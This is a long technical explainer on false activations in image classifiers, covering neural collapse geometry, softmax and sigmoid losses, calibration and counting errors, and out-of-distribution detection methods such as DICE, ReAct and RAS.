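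With a separate sigmoid for each class, the gradient of the usual loss with respect to each logit is still p_c − y_c, but p_c now depends only on that class's own logit. In the earlier example with logits of 4 and 1, the gradient pushing the "ship" logit down is 0.73, compared with 0.05 under softmax. Training therefore drives the logits of absent classes well below zero. But it can do this partly through a negative bias b_c, which leaves the positive contribution w_c · h in place.

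The gradient formula is exact, but training can still remove a false activation when its gradient is small. Practitioners often continue training long after the network labels every training picture correctly, and small updates can add up.

### The best arrangement for a few classes

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied this late phase in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. The representations of each class's training pictures converged on the class average. Measured from the overall average, the class averages became equal in length and separated by equal angles, and the class vectors lined up with them. Researchers call this neural collapse.

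The resulting shape is a simplex, the general form of the opposed pair, triangle and tetrahedron in the table above. It spreads K vectors of length 1 as far apart and as evenly as possible. The squared length of their sum equals K plus the sum of all the overlaps between different vectors. Since a squared length cannot be negative, the overlaps add up to at least −K. There are K(K − 1) of them, counting each pair twice, so their average is at least −K / (K(K − 1)) = −1/(K − 1). In a simplex, every overlap has exactly this value.

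With ten classes, the overlap is −0.11. If the overall average is zero, a truck picture with a representation of length 9 along the truck vector gets a truck logit of 9 and lowers every other logit by 1. No absent class receives a positive contribution, so there are no false activations in this ideal case. A simplex of K vectors needs only K − 1 dimensions, and a CIFAR-10 classifier with 512 dimensions has far more than the 9 it needs.

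Lack of room therefore cannot explain false activations between the class vectors of such a classifier. But neural collapse describes how the network represents the pictures it trained on. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 did not show the same collapse on test pictures. It also describes several settings in which networks with stronger collapse on the training pictures performed worse on new ones. A new picture of a truck has its own mixture of wheels, metal and windows, so its representation may not lie exactly along the truck vector.

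### More classes than dimensions

At most m + 1 vectors in m dimensions can all have negative overlaps with one another. To see why, suppose there were m + 2. With that many vectors, one can always find weights, some positive and some negative, for which the weighted sum of the vectors is zero. Moving the negative terms to the other side gives two equal sums with positive weights, built from two separate groups of vectors:

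u = Σ_A a_i w_i = Σ_B b_j w_j

The product of the two expressions for u is u · u, a squared length, so it cannot be negative. It is also a sum of terms a_i b_j (w_i · w_j), where w_i comes from one group and w_j from the other. If all the overlaps w_i · w_j were negative, the sum would be negative too, which is a contradiction. So at least one pair of classes must be perpendicular or overlap positively.

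Positive overlap becomes unavoidable only above the limit of 2m classes given earlier. *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues, 2026) credits both limits to a 1955 theorem by Rankin. ResNet-18 falls between the two limits, while face recognition is far beyond both. *Generalizing and Decoupling Neural Collapse via Hyperspherical Uniformity Gap* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) mentions systems with more than 85,000 classes, one for each person, and a typical width of 512.

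Liu and colleagues hypothesised that class vectors in such networks spread out evenly over a sphere. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon*, offered theoretical confirmation using a Grassmannian frame, a generalised simplex that exists for any number of classes and dimensions. Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, objected that networks trained with weight decay on many classes do not learn vectors of equal length and spacing. They instead fixed the length of every class vector and representation at 1 and divided the logits by a small number, the temperature, before applying softmax. Both are common practice when there are many classes.

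A low temperature magnifies the differences between logits. At a temperature of 1/30, a class whose logit is 0.1 below the correct one is about 20 times less likely than the correct class, and a class 0.5 below is about three million times less likely. Only the wrong classes with the highest logits then affect the loss noticeably. Jiang and colleagues prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, the best solutions maximize the smallest margin in the training set.

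The largest margin a representation of length 1 can give a class is the distance from that class's vector to the nearest weighted average of the other class vectors. The best arrangement of the class vectors maximises the smallest of these distances. In m dimensions, the best arrangement of K classes is a simplex when K is at most m + 1, and the distance is then K/(K − 1). In a plane, it is a regular polygon for any number of classes. The best distance is exactly 1 for m + 2 to 2m classes and less than 1 for more than 2m. For example, it is 0.69 for five classes in a plane, which form a pentagon.

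In a wide network, crossing the m + 1 limit therefore barely changes the best distance. With 512 dimensions, it is 1.002 for 513 classes and 1 for 514. Jiang and colleagues also show that the width needed for a given separation grows roughly as slowly as the logarithm of the number of classes. A network can thus represent many more classes than it has dimensions with a modest loss of margin, which helps to explain why training leaves the overlap in place.

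They tested the prediction on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, using a ResNet-18 with its width reduced to 10. At low temperatures, the representations converged on their class averages and the class vectors approached the best possible spacing. With 100 vectors in 10 dimensions, some overlaps must be positive even at the optimum, so more training of the same kind could not have removed those overlaps.

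Geometry only partly determines which classes end up close together. Jiang and colleagues trained a network of width 2 on automobiles, trucks, cats and dogs. The best arrangement for these four classes is a square, and in all five runs training placed cats and dogs at neighbouring corners. When the researchers forced them to opposite corners, test accuracy was 89.95%, compared with 91.90% and 92.13% for the other two arrangements. The directions from the centre of the square to neighbouring corners are perpendicular, while those to opposite corners have an overlap of −1. In the learned arrangement, a cat picture therefore strongly lowers the score of one of the vehicles and leaves the "dog" score roughly unchanged.

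Alcala and colleagues have since settled the case of m + 2 to 2m classes. The best arrangements are exactly those whose largest overlap is zero, and each representation then coincides with its class vector. Among these many arrangements, cross-entropy at a positive temperature favors those made of K − m perpendicular groups, each a simplex. For 1,000 classes in 512 dimensions and a sufficiently high temperature, the groups are 464 opposed pairs and 24 triangles. A picture of a truck would then lower the scores of one or two other classes and leave the remaining 997 or 998 at zero. A real ResNet-18 is unlikely to look like this, since related classes share features that pull their vectors together. For more than 2m classes, the exact shape of the best arrangements is still unknown except in two dimensions.

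### How far the proofs apply

These optimality proofs treat the representation of every training picture as a free variable, as if the layers before the final one could place each picture anywhere. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (Mixon, Parshall and Pi, 2020) introduced this simplification. It is reasonable for a network large enough to memorise its training set, but it ignores what the pictures contain, so a truck and a ship with the same painted metal sides can have completely unrelated representations. Mixon and colleagues acknowledge that a model with this simplification cannot generalise to new pictures. The proofs thus give the best arrangement of the classes when shared features don't constrain it, and an actual classifier may have more positive overlap than that arrangement does.

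The evidence is weaker for features than for classes. Nobody knows how many features a large classifier represents. The evidence that sparse features come to share dimensions during training consists of observations of small networks with artificial data, supported by calculations for the simplest cases.

### Why a wide network can behave like a narrow one

Counting dimensions can also overstate how much room a network has. Stevinson and colleagues found that weight decay can confine the representation to fewer dimensions than the layer provides. In experiments by Lecomte and others, which Shi and colleagues describe, random starting weights placed several features on the same neuron, and the features stayed there even though there were enough neurons for each to have its own. Training therefore does not always use spare room, although features that share a neuron do not necessarily interfere.

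Neural collapse narrows the space that the final layer uses. If ten class vectors form a simplex, they span only nine dimensions, whether the width is 9 or 512. The logits depend only on the part of the representation that lies in those nine dimensions, and two features that are perpendicular in the full space can overlap there. For example, suppose the width is 3 and every class vector has zero as its third number. The feature directions (0.71, 0, 0.71) and (0.71, 0, −0.71) are perpendicular, but they have the same dot product with every class vector because they differ only in the third number. If one is a feature of ships and the other appears on a truck that was not in the training data, the truck's feature raises the "ship" score as much as the ship's feature would.

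## How do small stray scores change probabilities and decisions?

In the pentagon of five classes, a picture with class 1 at strength 5 gave each neighbouring class a false activation of 1.55. Softmax exponentiates every logit, then divides each exponential by the sum of them all. The table shows both steps for the pentagon and for five perpendicular classes, where every absent class would have a logit of zero. The exponentials come from unrounded logits.

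| Class | Logit, perpendicular | Exponential | Probability | Logit, pentagon | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 148.4 | 0.974 | 5 | 148.4 | 0.940 |
| 2 and 5, each | 0 | 1 | 0.0066 | 1.55 | 4.69 | 0.030 |
| 3 and 4, each | 0 | 1 | 0.0066 | −4.05 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| Total | | 152.4 | 1 | | 157.8 | 1 |

The probability of the winning class, class 1, falls from 0.974 to 0.940, which makes no difference to someone who only wants the top answer. But each neighbour's probability rises from 0.0066 to 0.030, about four and a half times as much. Negative overlap reduces the probabilities of classes 3 and 4 to nearly zero, which slightly offsets the fall for class 1. If their logits had stayed at zero, class 1 would have dropped to 0.929.

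Leaks do more damage when they combine. When classes 2 and 5 are both active at strength 3, the logits are 1.85 for the absent class 1, 0.57 each for classes 2 and 5, and −1.50 each for classes 3 and 4. The exponentials of the five logits add up to 10.38, and class 1 contributes 6.39 of that. The absent class therefore gets a probability of 0.615, while the two classes in the picture get 0.171 each. If the class directions were perpendicular, classes 2 and 5 would get 0.465 each and class 1 would get 0.023.

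### How many small leaks add up

Dividing the softmax formula by the exponential of the correct class's logit z_t gives

p_t = 1 / (1 + Σ_{c≠t} exp(z_c − z_t))

Every absent class adds to the softmax denominator, however low its logit. Suppose a classifier has 1,000 classes, and the correct class has a logit of 10 while the other 999 have logits of 0. The exponential of 10 is 22,026, and each absent class contributes 1, so the correct class has a probability of 22,026 / 23,025 = 0.957.

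If the 999 logits of the absent classes instead scatter around zero in a bell curve with a standard deviation σ of 2, their average is still zero, but the positive and negative leaks do not cancel. A leak of +2 raises a class's contribution, exp(z), from 1 to 7.4, while a leak of −2 lowers it only to 0.14. The average of exp(z) over this distribution is exp(σ²/2), here 7.39. The absent classes then contribute about 7,382 in total, and the probability of the correct class falls to 22,026 / 29,408, or about 0.75. Lowering the correct logit by σ²/2, from 10 to 8, while leaving the others at zero would have the same effect.

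Many wrong classes together cause this drop. The largest of the 999 stray logits is about 6.5 on average, which gives that class a probability of about 0.02. Roughly half of the stray total comes from the 23 or so classes with logits above 4, and about 2% comes from the 500 or so with negative logits. *Instance-Wise Monotonic Calibration by Constrained Transformation* (2025) similarly suggests that, with very many classes, the lowest-ranked logits may be negligible for correcting a classifier's probabilities.

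Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, estimate the largest of many stray logits as μ + σ√(2 ln(C − 1)), where μ and σ are the stray logits' mean and standard deviation and C is the number of classes. In the example, this gives 7.4 instead of 6.5, because the formula becomes accurate only slowly as the number of classes grows. They also compare the plain average of the stray logits, here 0, with the logarithm of their average exponential, here 2, and softmax depends on the latter.

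A standard deviation of 2 is large for unrelated classes. Under the square-root rule, ten features of strength 5 in 512 dimensions produce a typical leak of 0.7. At a standard deviation of 0.7, the correct class would have a probability of 0.945. A standard deviation of 2 would require about 80 such features, or overlaps well above the random level, which related classes may have.

### Leaks that every class receives

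A leak that adds the same amount δ to every logit does not change the softmax probabilities, because exp(δ) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) show that adding one fixed vector Δw to every class vector produces such a leak, with a size δ = Δw · h that varies from picture to picture. Infinitely many final layers with different logits therefore give the same probabilities and cross-entropy loss.

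Sigmoids have no common denominator, so a leak that raises every logit equally does not cancel as it would in a softmax. If 999 absent classes have logits of −6, each has a probability of 0.0025, and these add up to about 2.5. A shared leak of 2 raises each probability to 0.018 and the total to about 18. The sigmoid loss penalises that increase, so training tends to reduce shared leaks.

Gairola and colleagues compared false activation under the softmax and sigmoid losses. They kept the earlier layers of several ResNet-50 networks fixed and trained a new final layer, once with each loss. They then arranged pictures of different classes in a grid and traced each class's logit back to the pixels. For one network, 52% of the positive contributions to a class's logit came from that class's own picture under the softmax loss, compared with 92% under the sigmoid loss. For another, the share rose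 from 19% to 51%. The rest came from pictures of other classes, so it was false activation, to the extent that the tracing method locates contributions correctly.

Part of the gap may have no effect on predictions. Gairola and colleagues built two softmax layers that gave identical probabilities for every picture but scored 65.7% and 11.9% on the same test. The loss also hardly affected accuracy. In three vision transformers, a newer type of network, the two versions differed in accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points.

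### Top answers and ranked lists

A classifier's top answer changes only if a stray logit exceeds the correct one. In the illustration with 1,000 classes, a stray logit would have to exceed 10, which is five standard deviations above the mean. This would happen in about 3 of 10,000 pictures. Accuracy therefore barely changes, even though the probability of the correct class falls by a fifth.

Faint or partly hidden objects are more likely to be misclassified. If the correct class has a logit of 6, each absent class has a 0.135% chance of exceeding it, and on average 1.35 of the 999 do. If the leaks are independent, the correct class ranks first in only 26% of such pictures but is in the top five in 99%, so top-5 accuracy would miss most of these errors.

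A top-5 list for a picture with one object has four places left for absent classes, and the stray logits determine which classes fill them. Shared features would tend to put similar classes there, such as other breeds when the picture shows a dog, while overlap between unrelated directions can put any class there.

### One threshold for every picture

A classifier with separate sigmoids usually reports every class whose probability exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, that means every class with a positive logit. Suppose the logits of 999 absent classes have a mean of −6 and a standard deviation of 2. Zero is then three standard deviations above the mean, and the expected number of false detections is 999 × 0.00135, or about 1.3 per picture. If the standard deviation were 1, there would be about one false detection per million pictures.

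Raising the threshold to 0.9, which corresponds to a logit of 2.2, reduces the false detections to about one in every 48 pictures, but the classifier then misses a real object with a logit of 2 (a probability of 0.88). Correlated leaks would concentrate the false detections in fewer pictures without changing their average number. For example, one snake might trigger several other snake classes at once.

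Li, Xiao and Shen (2025), in *BCE vs. CE in Deep Feature Learning*, compared the two losses with this kind of decision in mind. Besides ordinary accuracy, they report a "uniform accuracy", based on whether a single threshold separates the correct classes' scores from the wrong classes' scores across all pictures. They took networks already trained on ImageNet and trained them further with each loss.

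| Network | Accuracy, softmax | Accuracy, sigmoids | Uniform accuracy, softmax | Uniform accuracy, sigmoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 77.1% | 34.5% | 66.9% |
| ResNet-101 | 78.5% | 78.9% | 38.9% | 70.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 78.6% | 79.2% | 43.6% | 69.1% |

Networks trained with softmax and with sigmoids give about equally good top answers, but scores from the softmax-trained networks are much harder to compare between pictures. Softmax training only requires the correct class to score highest within each picture, so a wrong class in one picture can score higher than the correct class in another. The gap is smaller with fewer classes. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 reached a uniform accuracy of 85.2% with softmax training and 91.9% with sigmoids. Stronger data augmentation and a different training algorithm raised these to 94.3% and 95.2%, which narrowed the gap.

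Uniform accuracy measures false activation only indirectly, because it also drops when the correct classes' scores vary widely. It uses the raw scores, whereas someone with a softmax classifier would normally set a threshold on the probabilities.

Dubovik and colleagues track the share of test pictures on which only the correct class scores above 0.5, a measure closer to false detections. This share fell when they removed most of the connections between learned visual patterns and classes, and further training did not fully restore it. They then added a penalty for wrong classes that score above 0.5. A wrong class at 0.49 adds no penalty, so the classifier can avoid the penalty entirely and still have many weaker false activations.

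### Counts over many pictures

One can estimate how many pictures in a collection show a ship by counting those for which "ship" is the top answer, or by adding up the probability of "ship" over all the pictures. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls these methods "classify and count" and "probabilistic classify and count". The second uses more of the classifier's output, but it also adds up the effects of false activations.

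If "ship" trails the winner by 8.1 logits, its probability is about 0.0003. Adding up this probability over a million such pictures with no ships gives an estimate of about 300 ships, while counting top answers correctly gives none. Random errors partly cancel in the sum, but errors that all have the same sign accumulate, so a larger collection does not reduce the relative error.

The distortion is greatest for rare classes. Suppose the classifier gives pictures of ships an average ship probability of 0.9 and all other pictures an average of 0.0003. In a million pictures with 100 ships, the probabilities add up to about 390, with 90 from the ships and 300 from the other pictures. That is almost four times the true number of ships. With 200,000 ships, the ships contribute 180,000 and the other pictures 240, so the total is about 10% too low.

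*SignalCount* (Agius-D'Arrigo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports overestimates from a commercial system that counts text records matching a description. The system averages estimated probabilities over a sample of records and multiplies by the number of records. After its first correction of the probabilities, 10.4% of the records given about 0.13 on average actually matched, so these probabilities were about a quarter too high, while those of about 0.98 were only about 2% too high. Estimated counts were about 15% too high overall. The system's developers did the evaluation themselves and treated a language model's judgments as correct. They attribute the excess to probabilities that are nearly right on average over all records but wrong for individual descriptions. They did not investigate whether overlapping features contribute.

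If the average leak is known, one can subtract it. For N pictures with a summed probability S, an average probability of 0.9 on ships and 0.0003 on everything else, the corrected count is

n = (S − 0.0003N) / (0.9 − 0.0003)

For S = 300 and N = 1,000,000, this gives zero ships. But if the average leak in the new pictures is 0.0004 instead of 0.0003, it gives 111 ships when there are none.

*On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) notes that counting top answers is biased when class frequencies differ from those in training. Summed probabilities are accurate for a well-calibrated classifier when the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and labels does not.

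### Decisions that weigh costs

A low probability can also determine what to do when one error is much worse than another. Suppose missing class 2 is 100 times as bad as a false alarm about it. Raising the alarm then does less harm on average when the probability of class 2 exceeds 1/101, or about 0.01. In the first table, that probability is 0.0066 without overlap and 0.030 in the pentagon, so overlap triggers an alarm even though the top answer is the same.

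Negative overlap can suppress an alarm in the same way. If missing class 3 carries a loss of 200, the alarm threshold is about 0.005. The probability of class 3 would exceed this threshold if the directions were perpendicular, but in the pentagon it is only 0.0001. Even very small stray probabilities matter when the loss from a miss is extreme. If that loss is 10,000, a stray probability of 0.0003 represents an expected loss of 3. Softmax never gives an exact zero, although some other output functions can.

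### False activation and miscalibration

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the classes occur. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two versions. Top-class calibration requires only that the highest probability match how often the top answer is correct. Full calibration requires that, among all pictures with the same list of probabilities, every class occur as often as its probability indicates. A classifier can meet the first requirement and still divide the remaining probability wrongly among the other classes, which matters when the probabilities are used to estimate class counts or weigh the consequences of different errors.

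False activations can occur in a fully calibrated classifier. Suppose a group of blurred pictures all receive 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog", and 30% of them show dogs. The probabilities are right, but on each of the cat pictures, whatever evidence raised the "dog" logit is a false activation. A classifier can also be overconfident without false activations. If it gives "truck" a logit of 4 and "ship" a logit of 0, it has no false activation for "ship", but its probability for "truck" is 0.98, which is too high if only 90% of such pictures show trucks. Overlap can improve calibration by accident. The pentagon's 0.940 would be a better estimate than 0.974 if class 1 were correct 94% of the time.

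### What temperature scaling can repair

Temperature scaling can correct general over- or underconfidence in a trained classifier by dividing every logit by one positive number T before softmax. T is the value that minimises the average cross-entropy on labelled pictures that the network did not train on. A value above 1 flattens the probabilities, and a value below 1 sharpens them.

In the first pentagon example, setting T = 0.8 raises the winner's probability from 0.940 back to 0.974. But the two neighbours get 0.013 each, twice the 0.0066 they would have without overlap, and the other two classes get almost nothing. The correction doesn't restore the rest of the distribution because it scales genuine evidence and leaks by the same factor.

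Because T is the same for every class, it also leaves the order of the classes unchanged, so every top-1 and top-k list stays the same. In the second example, T = 2 lowers the absent class's probability from 0.615 to 0.41, but the class still ranks first. No temperature can bring that probability below 0.2, since the highest of five probabilities is at least a fifth.

Changing the temperature can, however, change the order of pictures by confidence, which matters to anyone who sends the least confident ones to a human or rejects unfamiliar inputs. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with four classes. Picture A has probabilities of 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05, and picture B has 0.40 for one class and 0.20 for each of the others. The classifier is more confident about A at first. At a temperature of 0.3, the top probability rises to 0.594 for A and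 0.771 for B. A's rises less because its second-highest probability is close to its highest.

Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset, and *probly* (2026) notes that it can correct errors that differ between classes, which a single temperature cannot. It could lower an exaggerated "ship" score, but it would treat a given ship logit the same whether a truck or a real ship produced it. Matrix scaling replaces each logit with a weighted sum of all the logits, so it can use the truck logit to correct the ship logit. In the earlier example, with logits of 4 for "truck" and 1 for "ship", subtracting a quarter of the truck logit from the ship logit removes the leak.

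Matrix scaling needs K(K + 1) adjustable numbers for K classes, or about a million for 1,000, so it easily overfits a small set of labelled pictures. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by penalising unnecessary complexity. In the 20 multiclass vision experiments of *CalArena*, this method beat nearly 95% of competing methods on average, while leaving the probabilities uncorrected beat fewer than 20%. Across the benchmark's multiclass tests, matrix scaling without suitable penalties was barely better than using a single temperature.

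Ambiguous pictures pose another problem, because their labels usually name only one class. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) used CIFAR-10 pictures, each labelled by about 51 people. Temperatures fitted to the full spread of human answers were about 1.3 times as high as those fitted to single labels, so fitting to single labels left too little probability for the alternatives that people also chose. The loss of accuracy was small for pictures, at about 0.003 on the Brier score, a squared-error measure. It averaged 0.079 for judgements about pairs of sentences, where people disagree more, but some of the language models in that test were only slightly better than chance.

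Correcting a classifier's outputs cannot recover information that the classifier has already lost. Berta and colleagues describe this in terms of the refinement error, the part of the loss that comes from failing to tell the classes apart. Such corrections can increase this error but never reduce it. In the pentagon, for example, the faint picture of class 1 and the picture of classes 2 and 5 share a representation, so any such correction gives them the same probabilities.

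## What happens when the input belongs to none of the classes?

Suppose an ImageNet classifier receives a photograph of lichen on a rock. None of its thousand classes is lichen, so every positive contribution to any logit is a false activation. Researchers call such a picture an out-of-distribution input. Softmax still divides a total probability of one among the thousand classes, and a single class may get most of it.

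Training gives little protection here. Cross-entropy lowers the score of any wrong class that gets a substantial probability on a training picture. But a picture of lichen may combine the branching of a coral, the colour of a cabbage and the rough surface of a stone wall in proportions that no training picture had, so no update has lowered the score of the class that this mixture favours in response to it. The negative biases in earlier layers give little protection either, because training set them to block the amount of interference that familiar pictures produce. The mixture can mislead the network without an adversarial attacker having chosen it.

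### The energy score and FPR95

To reject such pictures, one needs a number that is high for familiar pictures and low for unfamiliar ones. The simplest choice is the highest softmax probability. A common alternative is the energy score, the logarithm of the softmax denominator:

S = log Σ_c exp(z_c)

In the earlier two-class example, the logits (4, 1) and (1, −2) gave the same softmax probabilities. Their energy scores are 4.05 and 1.05, so unlike the probabilities, this score reflects the weaker evidence in the second case.

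Stray logits make the energy score less useful. In the earlier example with 1,000 classes, the picture with a logit of 10 for the correct class and 0 for the rest has an energy score of 10.04. An unfamiliar picture with a logit of 0 for every class scores 6.91. If the logits of absent classes scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 2, the scores rise to 10.29 and 8.91. The gap shrinks from 3.1 to 1.4 because the unfamiliar picture's score comes entirely from stray logits.

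Researchers usually measure a detector's errors with FPR95. They set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar pictures, then report the share of unfamiliar pictures it also accepts. A perfect detector has an FPR95 of 0%, and one that guesses at random has an FPR95 of 95%.

### Tracing stray logits to single connections

In *DICE*, Sun and Li (2021) examined how the individual connections of the final layer behave on unfamiliar pictures. A unit is one of the m numbers in the representation, and its contribution to the logit of class c is its activation times its weight for that class.

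Sun and Li trained a DenseNet-101 image classifier with a width of 342 on CIFAR-10 and sorted its units by their average contribution to the "airplane" logit on familiar pictures. Only some of the units contributed much to this logit when the picture showed an actual airplane. For photographs of house numbers, a sizeable share of the units contributed amounts that varied widely from picture to picture. The logit is the sum of all these contributions, so it varies too.

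Sun and Li's method, DICE, removes some of the final layer's connections after training, whereas other researchers train sparse final layers from the start to make them easier to interpret. DICE averages each unit's contribution to each class over the training pictures to form a table called the contribution matrix. It then keeps the connections with the largest averages and sets all other weights to zero. Sun and Li removed 90% of the weights for the CIFAR networks and 70% for ImageNet. They chose these percentages using images of random noise, so they needed no real unfamiliar pictures.

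The energy score uses the masked layer, but the original layer classifies every picture that the detector accepts. If the masked layer also classified them, ImageNet accuracy would fall from 75.20% to 73.82%.

Masking lowered FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from 68.45% to 49.72%, averaged over six collections of unfamiliar pictures. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it lowered the average over four collections from 58.41% to 34.75%. The benefit varied between collections. For the CIFAR-100 network, FPR95 fell from 87.46% to 54.65% on house numbers but stayed at about 79% on Places365, a collection of scenes.

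### The argument from variance

Sun and Li explain the improvement by a reduction in variance. If the contributions are independent, the variance of a logit is the sum of their variances, so removing t units lowers it by

σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ_t²

A narrower spread of scores leaves fewer unfamiliar pictures above the threshold. For example, suppose their scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 5, and the threshold is 8. About 16% of them pass if the standard deviation is 3, but about 7% pass if it is 2. Real contributions are not fully independent, but Sun and Li measured the correlations on pictures of house numbers and found that masking still reduced the variance.

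A useful mask must preserve the difference between familiar and unfamiliar pictures as well as reduce variance. Removing weights at random would also reduce variance, but when Sun and Li dropped a random 70% of the ImageNet weights, FPR95 rose to 76.28%. In the CIFAR-100 network, the average highest logit was higher for familiar pictures than for unfamiliar ones by 6.67 before DICE removed 90% of the weights and by 7.92 afterward.

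### Negative connections matter more than weak ones

Sun and Li's results for different amounts of masking suggest that the noise comes from something other than weak connections. Sun and Li give the opposite impression when they call the masked weights unimportant, as does *DAVIS* (2026) when it describes DICE as keeping only the most informative weights.

| Share of weights removed | FPR95, ImageNet | FPR95, CIFAR-10 |
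|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.41% | 26.55% |
| 10% | 40.25% | 21.92% |
| 30% | 34.70% | 21.75% |
| 50% | 34.58% | 21.76% |
| 70% | 34.75% | 21.76% |
| 90% | 40.10% | 21.76% |
| 99% | 75.79% | 57.57% |

On ImageNet, removing the lowest-ranked 10% of the weights achieves about three quarters of the improvement from removing 70%. Activations in these networks cannot be negative after ReLU, so a unit's average contribution has the same sign as its weight. The lowest-ranked connections are therefore the ones that lower a class's logit the most. Connections with averages near zero come later in the ranking, and removing them changed little. Sun and Li also tried removing the 70% of weights with the smallest magnitude, which keeps the large negative ones. That lowered FPR95 only to 52.81%.

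A negative contribution is not a false activation as defined here, because it lowers a score. It can still harm detection if it lowers the logits of some unfamiliar pictures much more than those of others, because the pictures it barely affects may then pass the threshold. DICE thus provides evidence of noise in the logits, but most of its benefit comes from removing negative noise. The mask does not remove a false activation that arrives through one of a class's strongest connections. For example, if the classifier relies on branching to recognise coral, the branches of a lichen raise the "coral" logit as much after masking as before.

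### A few overactive units

Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, looked only at the activations, not the weights. In a ResNet-50, the average activation on ImageNet pictures was nearly the same for every unit. On pictures of unfamiliar plants from the iNaturalist collection, the averages differed widely between units, and some were extremely high. ReAct therefore replaces each activation h_i with min(h_i, c), where c is a fixed cap. Sun and colleagues chose c so that 90% of activations on familiar pictures lie below it.

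For example, a class might have a weight of 1 on each of three units. A familiar picture with activations of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 then gets a logit of 2.4, and an unfamiliar one with activations of 0.1, 0.1 and 3 gets 3.2. Capping each activation at 1 helps because it leaves the familiar picture's logit at 2.4 but lowers the unfamiliar one's to 1.2.

On ImageNet, ReAct lowered FPR95 from 58.41% to 31.43%, slightly further than DICE did. The result depends on where the cap is set. A cap at the 99th percentile gave 44.57%, and one at the 65th gave 74.62%, which is worse than no cap.

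DICE is based on the assumption that unfamiliar pictures cause erratic contributions through many connections, and ReAct on the assumption that they overactivate a few units. Both assumptions can be true, and using the two methods together lowered FPR95 to 27.25%. DICE did better on photographs of textures, with an FPR95 of 31.72% compared with 47.30% for ReAct, while ReAct did better on the other three collections.

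Sun and colleagues propose a cause for the overactive units that does not involve overlap. Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each unit by the mean and spread of its values in training. These statistics are wrong for unfamiliar pictures. When the researchers recalculated the statistics from a batch of iNaturalist pictures, the extreme averages disappeared. The AUROC, which is the probability that a random familiar picture scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, rose from 89.95% to 99.59%, compared with 96.22% for ReAct.

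But batch normalisation cannot be the only cause. Sun and colleagues saw similarly irregular activations in networks with two other kinds of normalisation, and ReAct lowered FPR95 in those networks by 14.7 and 23.5 percentage points. The recalculation also uses a whole batch of inputs already known to be unfamiliar, which a working detector would not have.

### How the methods have held up

Later methods mostly edit the activations in other ways. SCALE multiplies all of a picture's activations by exp(r), where r is their sum divided by the sum of the largest ones. In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2026) propose RAS, which replaces a picture's largest activation with the average largest activation of familiar pictures, its second largest with the average second largest, and so on. They compared these methods on OpenOOD, a standard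 benchmark, with tuned settings for the competing methods. The table gives FPR95.

| Network and training set | Energy score alone | ReAct | DICE | SCALE | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 48.24% | 51.12% | 57.85% | 71.77% | 40.16% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 56.26% | 54.93% | 56.82% | 54.60% | 52.31% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 50.46% | 42.46% | 54.07% | 34.02% | 40.92% |
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet | 93.29% | 64.06% | 95.30% | 76.53% | 45.29% |
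| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 88.48% | 66.15% | 65.23% | 89.52% | 55.19% |

DICE is worse than the plain energy score in four of the five rows, including the one for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where it had cut FPR95 by more than 23 points in 2021. The test pictures are different in OpenOOD, which includes collections chosen to resemble the training classes and keeps only two of the four collections from the original ImageNet test. Masking therefore seems to help mainly with pictures that are very different from the training classes. It may also work better on some networks than others. *Catalyst* (2026) tests a DenseNet-101, the type of network Sun and Li used for CIFAR, and reports an average FPR95 of 14.52% for DICE, 10.26% for DICE with ReAct, and 8.42% for its own method with ReAct.

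With the plain energy score, the newer designs ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B/16 reject unfamiliar pictures hardly better than chance. According to Guglielmo and Masana, scaling fails on them because their final activations can be negative. If the activations are 3, 1 and 0, and only the 3 counts as large, r is 4/3. If they are 3, 1 and −2, r is 2/3, so the picture gets a smaller boost although its largest activation is the same. Negative activations also make the ranking in DICE less reliable, because a connection that lowers a class's logit on average may raise it for a particular picture.

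RAS lowers unusually high activations and raises unusually low ones. Guglielmo and Masana found that each change improves detection by itself. The overactive units that ReAct targets are therefore only part of what distinguishes unfamiliar pictures.

### Confident errors on familiar classes

A method that detects unknown classes may be poor at detecting mistakes on known ones. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tested whether scores rank a classifier's correct answers above its wrong ones when ImageNet classes appear in blurred, noisy or otherwise unusual pictures. For a ViT-B/16, the AUROC (where 0.5 is chance) was 0.854 for the highest softmax probability, 0.774 for the energy score, 0.771 for ReAct and 0.760 for DICE. For an EfficientNet-B4, the corresponding values were 0.832, 0.675, 0.664 and 0.546.

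The energy score is poor at detecting likely errors because it doesn't measure how close the classes' logits are. Logits of 5 and 5 give an energy score of 5.69, and logits of 5 and 0 give 5.01. The first input is more familiar by this measure, but its two classes each have a probability of 0.5, while the second input has a top probability of 0.993. A false activation that raises a wrong class's logit to match the correct one's therefore raises the energy score while making an error more likely.

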